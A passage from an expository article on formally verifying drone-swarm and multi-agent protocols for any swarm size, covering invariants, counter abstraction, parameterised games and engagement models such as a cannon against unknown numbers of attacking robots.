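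In their battle scenario, a red swarm flies at a valuable target and a blue swarm comes out to meet it. With 40 identically armed drones on each side, red destroyed all the blue drones and the target, because red drones steered around their opponents and blue drones did not. Over many combinations of numbers and weapons, the outcome depended on an effective number of attackers:

N_eff ≈ A · N_a · (λ_a/λ_d)^0.6

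Here N_a is the actual number of attackers, λ_a and λ_d are the two sides' rates of fire, and A depends on weapon ranges. Blue needs about 2 · N_eff drones to win. When both sides have the same range, A is about 0.83, so Blue needs about 83 defenders against 50 attackers with equal weapons. Doubling the defenders' rate of fire reduces this to about 55.

These break points are not emergence thresholds, because each result is an average over five random starts against an enemy that follows one fixed rule. An enemy free to choose its tactics might do much better. Clark and colleagues do not claim that the formula holds for other models. If performance does decline again in very large swarms, "the defence succeeds" has no emergence threshold, since that property would have to hold for every size above t.

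### Proving one system correct

Undecidability means that no single algorithm can give the right answer for every system, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular system is correct at every size.

The usual tool is an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start, remains true after every possible step, and implies the desired property. With n defenders and n attackers in the model with perfect shots, defender i is assigned to attacker i. The invariant is that, at the start of each round and for every i, either attacker i is down, or attacker i is far or near and defender i is ready.

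The invariant holds at the start, when all attackers are far and all defenders are ready. If attacker i is near, defender i fires and takes it down. If attacker i is far, defender i holds its fire and stays ready, and the attacker can at most come near. If attacker i is down, it stays down. So the invariant holds after every round, and no attacker ever arrives. The argument doesn't depend on the value of n, so it covers a million against a million as well as fifty against fifty, which was too large to check exhaustively.

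The hard part is finding the invariant. "No attacker has arrived" is not enough by itself, because it also holds when an attacker is near and its defender is reloading, and the next step may then make it false. The invariant must exclude such states too. *Inadequacy of Computable Loop Invariants* also shows a theoretical limit. It presents a correct program with one loop and three variables for which every invariant is undecidable, so no algorithm can tell which states satisfy the invariant.

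For realistic swarms, the case analysis is long enough that people make mistakes, so a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, is valuable. Balabonski, Courtieu and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Aided Formal Design of Swarm Robotics Algorithms*, used the proof assistant Coq to verify a family of protocols for any number of relay drones that keep a moving rescue team in contact with its base. They proved that no two drones collide and that the chain of relays never breaks.

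The protocol and its proof were designed together. In an early version, a drone that came too close to another withdrew from the chain, which could cut off the drone following it. The revised protocol therefore gives each drone a light that warns its neighbours that it may be about to withdraw. The invariant then needed supporting statements, such as the claim that every drone that withdraws had its light on beforehand. Proving this claim took 2,300 lines. Once all the supporting statements were in place, proving that the chain stays unbroken took only 50 more. The whole proof is about 10,500 lines long.

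Coq checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it, so automated proof search could in principle take over much of this work. The 1,060 lines that set up the model and state the theorem would still need a careful reading, because a correct proof is of little use if the model is wrong.

In this case the model assumes that all drones act in step, move exactly as intended and never fail; that the base never runs out of relays; and that a drone can see more than seven times as far as it can travel in one round. The guarantee is worst-case in that it holds for any path the rescue team takes within its speed limit, but it does not cover an enemy that shoots down a relay.

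## Abstractions that replace many agents with a small model

Experts wrote thousands of lines for the relay drone proof. A more automatic method is to build one small model that represents swarms of all sizes and search it with an ordinary model checker. The model usually records only which local states contain at least one unit, not how many units there are or which ones.

### Why a pass is a proof and a failure may be a false alarm

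A model that leaves out information must allow every behaviour consistent with the information it keeps. It therefore includes every behaviour of the real swarm and usually some that no real swarm could show. Computer scientists call this an over-approximation. If no run of the model reaches a bad state, this proves that no run of the real swarm does either. But a model run that does reach a bad state may be impossible for a real swarm, in which case the failure is spurious.

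Suppose a swarm shares one landing pad. Each drone is *flying* or *on the pad*, and the pad's controller is *free* or *busy*. A drone may land only when the controller is free. Landing makes the controller busy, and taking off makes it free again. Two drones are never on the pad at the same time, regardless of the swarm's size.

Now let a small model follow drones 1 and 2 individually and record only which local states the other drones occupy. It allows the following run:

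1. Another drone lands. The controller is busy, and the record shows some drones flying and some on the pad.
2. That drone takes off, and the controller becomes free. The record does not show how many drones were on the pad, so the model must allow for one still being there. In this branch, a drone that does not exist stays on the pad.
3. Drone 1 lands, and the controller is busy.
4. The phantom drone takes off, and the controller becomes free.
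5. Drone 2 lands next to drone 1.

The checker reports a collision that cannot happen in any swarm.

The logic is reversed for claims that some good run exists, such as the claim that the swarm *can* survive ten rounds. An over-approximation may contain a good run that no real swarm could follow, so a pass may be spurious.

### Following a few robots and merging the rest

The landing-pad model uses a construction designed for swarms of any size, from Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (2015). The robots are identical copies of a template and share a finite environment, such as the pad's controller. A robot can act alone or together with the environment, and some actions require all the robots and the environment to act at once.

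The property determines m, which here is the number of robots the model follows individually, not the size of an enemy force. For example, "No two drones are on the pad together" mentions two drones, so m = 2. Since the robots are identical, checking the property for robots 1 to m is enough.

A single abstract robot replaces all the others. Its state is the set of local states that at least one of the merged robots occupies. A template with ten local states has at most 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 such sets, however many robots there are.

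When a merged robot moves from one local state to another, the new state joins the set. The old state either stays in the set, because other robots are still there, or drops out, because that robot was the last one. Kouvaros and Lomuscio call the first case a "grow" action and the second a "shrink" action, and the model always allows both. All robots can take an action together only if every occupied state permits it, and that action moves the whole set at once.

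Every real run has a counterpart in this model. Whenever a merged robot moves, the counterpart takes the shrink action if the robot was alone in its local state and the grow action otherwise. So if the abstract model satisfies the property, every swarm of more than m robots does too.

If the abstract model violates the property, the method looks for a cutoff, a swarm size beyond which the answer no longer changes. It tries c = m + 1, m + 2 and so on. For each c, it runs a simulation test between the real swarm of c robots and an abstract model that follows c − 1 robots individually. Whenever the abstract model can reach a state in which one of the first m robots takes some action, the real swarm must be able to reach a state in which the same robot takes the same action. If the test succeeds, c real robots can reproduce everything the abstract model allows those m robots to do.

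The test must also rule out interference in larger swarms. An action that all robots take together needs every robot to be ready, so a single extra robot could block it. The test requires that any extra robot can always reach the local state of some robot that is ready. If c passes both parts of the test, it is a cutoff, and checking the real swarms from m to c robots gives the answer for every size.

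The search for c may never end. In the landing-pad example, no number of real drones can put drones 1 and 2 on the pad together, so no c passes the test and the method never produces a result.

### The alpha algorithm

Kouvaros and Lomuscio tested the method on the alpha algorithm, which is designed to keep a swarm of robots together using short-range radio. Winfield and colleagues published the algorithm in 2008. A robot counts as connected if at least α robots are within range. It starts in "forward" mode and drives straight while connected. If it loses its connection, it turns round and switches to "coherence" mode, in which it drives straight until it is connected again. It then makes a random 90-degree turn and returns to forward mode.

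The test used a 5 × 5 grid whose edges wrap around, a sensor range of 1 and α = 2. All robots started in the same cell, and each chose its own direction. The property tested, connectedness, requires every robot to know that it will be connected infinitely often. Dixon, Winfield, Fisher and Zeng had already found in 2012 that this fails for three robots. A larger swarm might still have achieved it, since a lost robot would have more robots to run into.

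The abstract model violated the property, but this result was inconclusive. The simulation test then succeeded at c = 3, after about nine minutes. Checking the real swarms of one, two and three robots showed that connectedness holds only for two. Since 3 is a cutoff, connectedness fails for every swarm of three or more robots.

In the failing run, two robots set off east and the third goes west. After one step the third robot is two cells from the others and out of range, so it turns round and follows them. The pair stay connected to each other, so they never turn, and because all three move at the same speed, the third robot stays two cells behind forever. With only two robots, both lose their connection when they go opposite ways, so both turn round and they meet again.

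(These results require a robot to count itself towards α. Kouvaros and Lomuscio define α as a number of neighbours, but under that rule two robots could never be connected at all.)

They also checked real swarms of increasing size directly:

| Robots | States | Time | Connectedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 423 | 1 s | fails |
| 3 (cutoff) | 177,243 | 15 s | fails |
| 5 | 2.76 × 10^34 | 197 s | fails |
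| 7 | not finished | timeout | no result |

The state count for five robots looks wrong. From one to three robots, each added robot multiplied the number of states by about 20, which would give about 74 million states for five. The figure may be a misprint or a side effect of how the tool encodes the model. Either way, the cutoff covers even a swarm of seven thousand robots, far more than the seven at which direct checking stopped working.

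The model leaves out collision avoidance, so any number of robots can share a cell. Kouvaros and Lomuscio explain that their method cannot handle it because the method assumes a finite environment. If each cell held only one robot, a 26th robot would have nowhere to go on this grid, and a claim about "every swarm size" would be meaningless. Their later paper, *Parameterised Verification of Infinite State Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction*, allows the variables that describe each agent to take infinitely many values. It adds a further layer of abstraction by replacing the exact values with the answers to a few yes-or-no questions about them.

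### Faults, losses and reinforcements

Some units will be damaged in a fight. *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2017) models malfunctions in some of the robots running the alpha algorithm. A faulty robot may get stuck in one direction, adopt a wrong one, misjudge whether it is connected, or fail to switch modes. Any of these faults can occur at any step, so a guarantee covers the worst possible timing.

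A property may well fail if every robot is faulty, so it is more useful to ask what share of faulty robots the swarm can tolerate. Kouvaros and Lomuscio set this share by adding an opening phase in which the environment makes one robot in every λ faulty. The healthy robots satisfied connectedness with one faulty robot in four, but not with one in three. The paper reports tolerance below 33 percent, but these two results leave shares between 25 and 33 percent unresolved.

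This is consistent with the 2015 result, in which even healthy swarms failed, because the starting conditions differ. Here the robots together cover all four directions at the start, which excludes the run with two robots going east and one going west.

The opening phase is useful for modelling engagements because it relates two numbers without fixing either, as a claim about m ≤ n would also have to do. But a faulty robot is a poor substitute for an enemy because it cannot shoot, even though it can take the worst of its available actions at the worst moment.

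Losses and reinforcements change the size of the swarm during a run. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) covers systems that agents can join or leave at any moment. Verification is undecidable in general for such systems, but it becomes decidable if an agent's next state depends only on which actions the agents perform, not on who performs them or how many do.

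The method for this class adds two local states to the template, "not yet joined" and "gone". Joining and leaving become ordinary moves, and the swarm again has a fixed but unknown size, so the existing procedures apply. This works only if finitely many agents join in any run. Agents also cannot return once they are gone, so the model must treat a drone that withdraws to recharge as inactive rather than gone.

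In one of their examples, losses break a protocol that is otherwise correct. Trains share a tunnel, and a controller keeps the light red while a train is inside. Two trains are never in the tunnel together, even when trains can vanish. But a train that vanishes inside the tunnel never reports that it has left, so the light stays red. A swarm in which drones take turns to fire would have the same problem if the enemy shot down the drone whose turn it was.

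A model that lets any agent leave at any time over-approximates enemy fire. A property that passes verification in this model holds under every pattern of losses, including ones no enemy could inflict. However, the model also allows every unit to disappear at once, so no property that needs survivors can pass. Imposing a limit such as "at most ten losses" would require adding a count of losses to the model.

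### Swarms that act by chance

Many swarm algorithms rely on random choices, so their guarantees have to be probabilistic. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano added probabilities to the grow-and-shrink construction and allowed several types of unit, with any number of each. Some steps are random, and a scheduler determines the rest, including the order in which units act. The analysis assumes the scheduler makes the bad outcome as likely as possible. The abstract model gives an upper bound on that probability for all larger swarms. If the bound is too high to prove the property, the tool returns "FAIL", which means the result is inconclusive.

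Their jamming example has two opposing groups. Transmitters try to get messages through on four channels while jammers block them. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 on a clear channel and 0.3 on a jammed one, and the receiver accepts at most one message per round. These are the upper bounds on the probability that some messages are still missing at the end:

| Messages to send | After 25 rounds | After 45 rounds |
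|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| 14 | 0.994 | 0.509 |

The largest case had about 1.1 million states and took just under five minutes. But the bounds are the same as for a much simpler problem, with one attempt per round that succeeds with probability 0.3. The chance of fewer than six successes in 25 rounds is then 0.194, and the other three entries match in the same way. In the worst case, every attempt meets a jammed channel and no second transmitter helps. The tool shows that no combination of numbers and timing is worse than this, but its bound is no better for a force that faces only a few jammers.

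A single bound that covers every swarm size can be useless for a particular size. In another of their examples, robots with noisy sensors stop when they believe they have reached a target area, and signal robots without sensors to stop too. The more robots have sensors, the more likely it is that one of them stops too early and misleads the rest. This probability approaches 1 as the number of robots with sensors grows, so the abstract bound is 1 even for a swarm with a single sensor.

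Lomuscio and Pirovano's earlier paper, *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2018), relies on the fact that an action that is rare for one unit is almost certain to be taken by at least one unit in a large swarm. If each unit takes some action with probability 0.01, the chance that none of 1,000 units takes it in a given step is about 0.00004. Their abstract model therefore assumes that every action some unit might take does occur. From this they calculate a number of units above which the property holds with the required probability. The method covers only a fixed number of steps, because over unlimited time there would eventually be a step in which no unit takes the action. Every unit also follows fixed probabilities, so the model cannot represent an enemy that chooses its moves.

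### Units controlled by neural networks

In *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024), Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell extended the approach to agents that perceive the world through a neural network and choose actions by ordinary program rules. They tested it on a guarding game. Each agent starts with three health points and can have at most four. An agent loses two points when it guards and regains one when it rests while another agent guards. If nobody guards, every agent loses three. A small network, trained in games among four copies of itself, determines from an agent's health whether that agent volunteers to guard.

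In a colony of only two agents, both can still be alive after two steps but not after three. With three or more agents, two given agents can both still be alive after every number of steps tested, up to five. This is because three agents taking turns each lose two points and regain two in every cycle, while two agents taking turns each lose two and regain only one.

This result shows what can happen if the agents make the right choices. The worst-case version, that they survive whatever the agents choose, fails after one step whenever there are more agents than are named in the property. An agent that volunteers may still rest, and if all of them rest, everyone drops from three points to zero. For a defence, the worst-case version is relevant when the enemy can influence the agents' choices, for example by luring every guard away.

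The procedures are sound and complete, but only for a fixed number of steps, because verification over unlimited time is undecidable for agents with neural networks. An agent can react only to which actions occurred, not to how many agents took them. Verification was slow even with a network of two hidden layers of four neurons each. Checking six real agents over four steps reached the one-hour limit, and checking the abstract model with three individually followed agents over five steps took 37 minutes.

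### When "none or some" loses nothing

For some systems the record of occupied states is exact, so even a failure found using it is real. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Precise (0,1)-Counter Abstraction* (Eichler, Jacobs and Weil-Kennedy, 2024) identified a broad class of such systems. Roughly, adding units to local states that are already occupied must not change which local states the swarm can occupy next.

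In some systems, if one unit can reach a state, any number of units can reach it in a large enough swarm. This is true when units communicate by radio messages that any receiver may miss, because if one drone can hear a message and start tracking, any number of drones in the same state can do so too. It is also true if units react to whether *some* unit is in a given state, if all units move on a common signal, or if units share memory and none can read and change a value in a single step. The last condition rules out locks such as the landing pad. For all these systems, deciding whether any swarm can reach a bad state is PSPACE-complete, the same difficulty as for a fixed group of processes.

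The record is not exact when units interact in pairs or when every broadcast reaches every unit. This is a problem for modeling combat, because a shot that takes down one attacker is a pairwise interaction. One defender becomes unloaded and exactly one attacker disappears, so the number of attackers matters.

More recent work keeps more of the information. *Counting Abstraction for the Verification of Structured Parameterized Networks* (Bozga, Iosif and colleagues, 2025) starts from rules that describe how to build a network of any size, such as a chain or a tree. It uses these rules to generate a finite set of Petri nets, which count the units in each local state. The nets still over-approximate the real network, so verification can report failures that the real network cannot have.

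Bertrand and Ghorpade (2026), in *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems*, avoid spurious failures by using a sound and complete translation. They study algorithms in which each process may run through infinitely many rounds at its own pace, and translate the verification problem into one about a system with finitely many counters. Existing model checkers can take the translated problem as input, but they may run forever on it because the original problem is undecidable.

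### What the abstraction discards

Combat depends on several kinds of information that these models drop. The most important is the number of units. Take the model with perfect shots again, with one ready defender and all attackers near the base. Suppose the small model records only whether there are "some" or "no" attackers near, and the defender fires once:

| Attackers near | Record before the shot | Attackers near after the shot | Records the model allows after the shot |
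|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | some | 0 | some, or none |
| 2 | some | 1 | some, or none |
| 50 | some | 49 | some, or none |

The three rows are identical in the small model, so "some attackers remain" can mean one attacker or fifty. One defender can always stop one attacker, but the model has a run in which a phantom attacker survives the shot and reaches the base while the defender is reloading. Adding defenders does not help, because the phantom can survive every shot. The defence therefore fails in this model for any number of attackers and defenders, although in reality it holds exactly when m ≤ n.

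The model gives no useful guarantee for the attackers either. In the real engagement, fifty attackers who advance together always get past one defender, but the model includes a run in which a single shot removes them all.

Counting units up to a slightly higher limit still leaves larger numbers indistinguishable. Pnueli, Xu and Zuck's 2002 counter abstraction distinguishes none, one and many, so it separates one attacker from fifty but not two from fifty. Recording "none, one, two, or three or more" for each of ten local states gives 4^10, or about a million, possible values per force, and still does not separate four attackers from fifty. Roupin shows, however, that if identical units share a single exact counter that starts at zero, deciding whether any unit can reach a given state takes very little memory, even when units can test whether the counter is zero. Such a counter could hold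 the number of targets that scouts have reported and no one has yet engaged.

The abstraction also discards the identities of units it does not follow individually. The proof that the better defence rule works for any number of pairs depends on defender i being ready for attacker i. Knowing that some defenders are ready and some attackers are near does not establish whether they are paired with each other. The property fixes in advance how many units are followed individually.

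The abstraction can represent geometry only as precisely as a finite grid allows. Two merged drones in the same cell produce the same record as one drone, so the model can't detect a collision between them. A finer grid gives each drone more local states, as does tracking differences between units, such as damage, ammunition or fuel. Lomuscio and Pirovano warn that the abstract model may grow exponentially with the number of local states. For the template with 10,000 local states, the merged units alone could have 2^10,000 records, or about 10^3010. The full model of 50 drones against 50, which lists every drone separately, has only 10^400 states.

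## One force against an opponent of unknown size

Defenders usually know their own forces but not how many attackers are coming. In *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020) study this case through a small example in which one robot cannon guards a target against any number of attacking robots.

### A cannon against any number of robots

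Each robot has to move to waypoint A or B, and from there to the target. Snow may block some of the paths, and nobody knows in advance which. The cannon can fire a blast at a waypoint where there are robots, which hits at least one of them. It can also direct an electromagnetic pulse at either waypoint, but not both, and no robot can move there while the pulse is on. The cannon can keep firing blasts during the pulse. The two sides take turns, and the cannon goes first.

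The cannon's plan is to keep the pulse pointed at A, fire a blast at B whenever robots arrive there, and otherwise wait.

Whether this works depends on what a blast does to a group. In the model, being hit is an action that a robot performs jointly with the cannon. Under what Felli and colleagues call the concurrent rule, every robot that can take part in a joint action must do so. A blast then destroys every robot at B, and the plan is safe against any number of attackers. Under the interleaved rule, at least one robot must take part and the others may sit the action out. Two robots can then move to B together, the blast hits one, and the other reaches the target on its next move. (The names are slightly misleading here, since the two robots in the winning attack do move at the same time. They differ only in how the blast affects them.)

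A lone robot cannot get through under either rule. Two robots might also fail, because the blast may hit both. So under the interleaved rule neither side has a plan that is certain to work.

The plan can handle any number of attackers because one blast hits everyone at the waypoint. The defenders in the earlier perfect-shot model cannot do this because each shot stops only one attacker. To hold against any number of attackers, a defence needs a weapon that affects all of them at once or terrain that lets only a few approach at a time.

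### Searching backwards from the target

Felli and colleagues store the robots' positions in an array, a list with one cell per robot and no fixed length. A second array records which robots the cannon has destroyed. A formula such as "some robot is at the target" then describes a set of bad states without fixing the number of robots. As with well-structured systems, the search works backwards from the bad states. The system is unsafe if the search reaches a starting state, and safe if a step back yields no new states before that happens. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula about data such as arrays can be true, makes both checks.

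For the cannon's plan under the interleaved rule, the search goes roughly as follows:

1. Some robot is at the target.
2. Before the robots' last move, an intact robot was at B, because the pulse kept everyone away from A.
3. Before the cannon's last move, two intact robots were at B. The plan required a blast, and the blast had to hit one robot and miss the other.
4. Before that, two robots were at the start, with the pulse on A and the way through B free of snow.

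The cannon's opening move leads from the starting position to this state, so the plan is unsafe. The search has also found that the smallest successful attack takes two robots, without trying any sizes. Under the concurrent rule, the search cannot go back from step 2, because no blast at B leaves an intact robot there.

For interleaved systems, the search finds every fault and raises no false alarms, but on a safe system it may run forever. Felli and colleagues prove that it always stops if the system also meets a "locality" condition. Under this condition, the rules and the safety property may compare each robot's data with fixed values, as in "robot 1 is at B and robot 2 is at B", but not with another robot's data, as in "robot 1 flies at the same height as robot 2". Each set of states in the search is then defined by the minimum number of robots of each kind. A list of such sets cannot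 keep growing, for the same reason as in well-structured systems.

The cannon example meets the locality condition, but the proof of termination does not cover the concurrent rule, the one under which the plan works. That rule refers to every robot at once, and the method cannot guarantee that all of them are included, so some robots may drop out of a run. A "safe" verdict is still reliable, but an "unsafe" one may be a false alarm.

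The checker took 2.7 seconds on a 2015 laptop to find, correctly, that the basic example was unsafe. But the cannon was free to use its weapons in any way, and in the counterexample it never fires. It points the pulse at B, the robots go to A, it switches the pulse to A, and the robots go on to the target. The checker therefore needed 2.7 seconds to find a blunder by the cannon, which doesn't show how long it would take to prove that a defence works. The researchers' other example, in which any number of ordinary and priority trains share a tunnel, is a better guide to how long a proof takes. Proving that two trains are never inside together took 6.7 seconds, and 58 seconds with four kinds of ordinary train.

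These times grow with the number of kinds of robot but not with the number of robots. When Felli and colleagues added copies of the robot template to the cannon example, the checker made over 800,000 calls to the solver with three templates and 4 million with four. An attacking force of scouts, jammers, decoys and strike drones would need four templates. Detail also slowed the check, which became much faster when the two sides no longer had to take turns.

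### When one player does not know how many opponents there are

The search can check the cannon's plan but can't find one. Finding a plan against an unknown number of opponents can be modelled as a concurrent parameterised game, in which one player, usually called Eve, faces k opponents who may collude. Eve doesn't know k. Play moves between a finite number of vertices, each representing a situation. In each round, all players choose their actions at the same time, and Eve then sees the next vertex. Δ(v, a, k) is the set of vertices that can follow v if Eve plays a against k opponents. Eve needs a single strategy that reaches a target vertex for every k, whatever the opponents do.

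Suppose k raiders are approaching a base that Eve commands. She can intercept them herself, which works only if there are at most two. She can call for support, but headquarters ignores raids by fewer than three. She can also scan the area first.

| Action | One or two raiders | Three or more raiders |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | base secure | base lost |
| Call for support | base lost | base secure |
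| Scan | report: "small raid" | report: "large raid" |

Neither intercepting nor calling works for every k. To find out whether Eve can still win, one builds the knowledge game, an ordinary game between Eve and one adversary. Its positions are pairs (v, K), where K is the set of values of k that are still possible. At the start, K contains every positive whole number. When Eve plays a at v, the adversary picks a next vertex v′ that at least one number in K allows, and K shrinks to

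K′ = {k in K : v′ is in Δ(v, a, k)}.

After a scan, the position is either ("small raid", {1, 2}), from which Eve wins by intercepting, or ("large raid", {3, 4, 5, …}), from which she wins by calling for support. So she has a winning strategy.

Now suppose a large force can hide most of its drones from the scan. The scan can then report "small raid" for every k, so that report doesn't shrink K, and either remaining action may lose the base. Scanning again doesn't help, because the raiders can hide again. Eve could win for any k if she knew it, but she has no strategy that works without that knowledge. The adversary in the knowledge game can leave k undecided as long as at least one value remains consistent with everything Eve has seen.

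*Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games* (Bertrand, Bouyer and Staquet, 2025) gives an example where even a perfectly reliable test fails. Eve can test for exactly one opponent or for exactly two, but the opponents choose which test takes place. Two opponents always choose the test for one, so she never learns that there are two.

Eve has a winning strategy in the original game exactly when she has one in the knowledge game. Only finitely many sets K can arise, though there may be exponentially many. Deciding whether Eve can win is PSPACE-complete if the conditions on k are simple, such as "at most two" or "even", but would take only polynomial time if she knew k. These results concern reaching a target, but the knowledge game also works for safety properties, because a run into a bad vertex is finite and consistent with at least one value of k.

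If Eve can win knowing only that k is in K, she can also win knowing that k is in some smaller part of K. The new algorithms therefore need to store only the largest sets from which she wins at each vertex. These sets form an antichain, meaning that none of them contains another. For the base with the deceptive scan, the antichain consists of {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, …}. This is more useful than a plain "no", because the commander can see from it what intelligence the base would need.

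The test games had up to 126 vertices, with up to 32,768 possible knowledge sets for each vertex, and the time limit was five minutes. On one family of games that Eve cannot win, an older search took 109 seconds and the better antichain algorithm took 0.07. On some games that she can win, the older search took under a millisecond, compared with 66 seconds for the antichain approach. The older search stops once it has found a strategy from the starting vertex, whereas the antichain algorithms find every position from which Eve can win. On the games built from the largest logical formulas, the older search always ran out of time and both antichain algorithms always finished.

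The main weakness of these games as models of combat is that k never changes and the opponents have no states of their own. A game with finitely many vertices cannot track how many attackers are left when their number is unbounded. The games are a better model of a commander working out what kind of attack is under way than of one wearing an attacker down.

### Opponents with states of their own

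Bertrand, Dewaskar and colleagues (2018), in *Controlling a population*, give each member of the opposing force a state. A yeast experiment inspired their game. Researchers can change the liquid around the cells, but every cell gets the same liquid and reacts in its own way. In the game, a controller applies one action at a time to m identical agents, and an adversary chooses how each agent reacts. The controller wins if all the agents are in a target state at the same moment. The population control problem is to decide whether the controller can win for every m.

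One of the paper's examples can be restated as a jamming problem. Each attacking drone picks one of two radio channels, and the defender sees the choices and jams one channel. Drones on the jammed channel land for good, and the others choose again. If the defender always jams the channel with more drones, at least half of the remaining drones land in each round. A million drones therefore last at most 20 rounds, and the defender wins for every swarm size m.

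The same defender loses against infinitely many drones, because half of an infinite force is still infinite. A model that records only which states are occupied wrongly predicts the same loss.

Bertrand and colleagues corrected this without counting agents. Their algorithm still tracks only which states are occupied and which moves at least one agent makes, but it counts the game as a win for the controller whenever the opponent's play would need an endless supply of agents. In the jamming game, the attackers can hold out forever only if at least one more drone lands in every round, which no finite force can sustain. With this rule, the controller wins the simplified game exactly when it wins for every finite m. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, and the algorithm's strategies do not depend on exact head counts.

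A controller that can handle m agents can also handle fewer, so it either wins for every m or fails from some number upwards. This cutoff can be enormous even when each agent is simple. For one family of agents with 2n + 7 states, the controller first fails at m = 2^(2^n + 1) + n:

| States per agent | Smallest population the controller cannot handle |
|---|---|
| 13 | 515 |
| 15 | 131,076 |
| 17 | 8,589,934,597 |

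The construction combines the halving game with a clock. Adding two states per agent doubles the time on the clock, which roughly squares the number of agents the controller can handle. Checking sizes one by one up to such a cutoff is infeasible. The table also shows that a defence may be adequate even if it does not work for every m. For example, a defence that first fails against 8.6 billion drones is good enough against any force that someone could build.

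Even when the answer is "yes", the controller may take too long to be useful. Bertrand and colleagues prove that for some types of agent with n states, any controller needs m^((n−2)/2) steps to control m agents. With ten states and 50 agents, that is 6.25 million steps, or 72 days at one step per second.

### When a force does not know its own size

After a bad launch or heavy losses, drones may not know how many of their own side are left. Bertrand, Bouyer and Majumdar (2020) study a coalition in this position. The environment secretly picks the number of agents, k. The agents don't communicate, so each one chooses its actions using only its own number in the line and the vertices visited so far. Together they must avoid every bad vertex, whatever the value of k.

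In one example, play passes through one vertex if k is even and through another if k is odd. Later, every agent must play *a* if k is even and *b* if k is odd. The coalition can win, but only if its members remember which vertex they passed. A longer version tests whether k is a multiple of 2, 3, 5 and so on through the primes. After ten tests, the agents may have to tell apart 1,024 different histories. In general, a safe strategy can require exponential memory. Deciding whether one exists is PSPACE-hard and can be done in exponential space, so the problem's exact complexity is unsettled.

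If the coalition has to reach a goal rather than avoid a bad vertex, nobody knows whether any algorithm can decide the question in general. *Reach together* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2025) solves a special case in which the agents play the same simple game repeatedly. Each round ends in success, failure or no result, depending on the agents' choices and their number. The agents need one sequence of joint moves that eventually succeeds for every population size and never fails before that. Deciding whether such a sequence exists is PSPACE-complete.

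Whether a strategy can work for every swarm size can depend on arithmetic. In one example, one kind of move succeeds for every size that is one more than a multiple of p, and another succeeds for sizes that are q less than a size that has already succeeded. Every size can succeed exactly when p and q have no common factor greater than 1. With p = 4 and q = 7, a strategy exists that works for every size. With p = 4 and q = 6, every odd size can succeed but no even size can, so trials with one, three and five drones could all succeed without revealing the problem. These repeated games have no enemy, so the strategy only has to cope with the unknown number of agents.

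### What the opponent's template assumes

A proof that covers any number of opponents still relies on a template of what each opponent can do, and an error in that template can be worse than an error in the number. The cannon's attackers are assumed to move to A, to B and to the target. If one of them can fly straight over both waypoints, or shoot at the cannon, the proof no longer applies, and that single robot may be enough to defeat the plan.

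The remedy is to write a template that permits every physically possible action in every state. If the template can do everything a real drone can, the model is an over-approximation. A safety property that holds against any number of copies of the template then holds against any number of real drones, whether a person, a fixed program or a neural network chooses their actions. The defender still has to guess what the enemy's drones can do, but not what tactics they will use.

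Such a template must also drop any rule that forces an opponent to do something, unless physics enforces it. The concurrent rule requires every robot at the waypoint to be hit. Without this requirement, the interleaved rule applies and the cannon's plan fails. If a real blast destroys everything at the waypoint, this defeat is spurious. The defender can then restore the requirement, but only with evidence about the blast.

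A permissive template produces many such defeats, and some depend on agents waiting forever, which no machine does. *Optimally Controlling a Random Population* (Gimbert, Mascle and Totzke, 2024) gives an example in which a controller has to bring all the agents to a target. It can do this only one agent at a time, because if two set off together they may end up needing opposite commands. An adversary can win by keeping every agent at the start forever. If the agents choose their moves at random instead, eventually exactly one sets off. The controller can bring that one to the target and repeat the process, so it wins with probability 1 however many agents there are.

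Replacing a thinking enemy with chance is unsafe, and it doesn't make the problem easier in general, because Gimbert and colleagues prove that the random version is also EXPTIME-complete. But comparing the two versions shows what causes the defeat. Real drones cannot hover forever, and adding a battery to the template would rule out endless hovering but require more local states.

Other spurious defeats come from unrealistic luck or numbers. In the two-robot attack on the cannon, the model allows the blast to miss whichever robot the attackers need, as often as necessary. The model may also allow the enemy to win by drawing on an unlimited supply of drones, which no real enemy has. In the knowledge game, a defender can limit the number to 50, for example, by starting with K = {1, 2, …, 50}. Felli and colleagues leave limits on numbers to future work.

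Designers would probably start with a permissive template and tighten it after each spurious defeat. The tool from Felli and colleagues translates a counterexample into a sequence of moves, such as "pulse B, go to A, pulse A, go to target", but the user has to judge whether those moves could really happen and revise the model by hand. Every restriction that removes a spurious defeat is also an assumption about the enemy. A limit on speed or battery life holds until the enemy gets better drones, which takes time and which the defender may notice. A restriction based on how the enemy has attacked so far, such as always coming through A or B, may no longer hold in the next attack.

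## Two forces that are both of unknown size

Planners may have to choose a defence before they know how many attackers will come or how many of their own drones will be able to fly after breakdowns and earlier losses. In *Parameterized Synthesis for Fragments of First-Order Logic over Data Words*, Bérard, Bollig and colleagues (2019) let both numbers vary and ask when an algorithm can tell whether one side has a winning strategy.

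### What each side controls and what the specification can count

The defenders are the player System, which has to meet the specification, and the attackers are the player Environment, which tries to prevent this. Each player has its own drones and its own short list of actions. There may also be shared drones that both players can act on.

A run is a list of events, such as "drone 7 takes off". System's strategy is to pick the next event or pass, based on the whole list so far. In effect, a central commander sees everything and directs every drone, though a real swarm can't rely on having one. Environment may act at any time, even many times in a row, but it can't block System forever.

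The specification is a logical formula about the whole run. It can state that the same drone performed two actions, but not which came first. Bérard and colleagues prove that every such formula amounts to counting how often each action occurred on a drone, up to a threshold B, and how many drones have the same counts, up to a threshold K. The specification can therefore require that at least three drones took off exactly once, but not that more defenders than attackers took off, because that comparison has no upper limit. It also can't require that every jammed drone landed afterwards, since that depends on order.

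### The vector game

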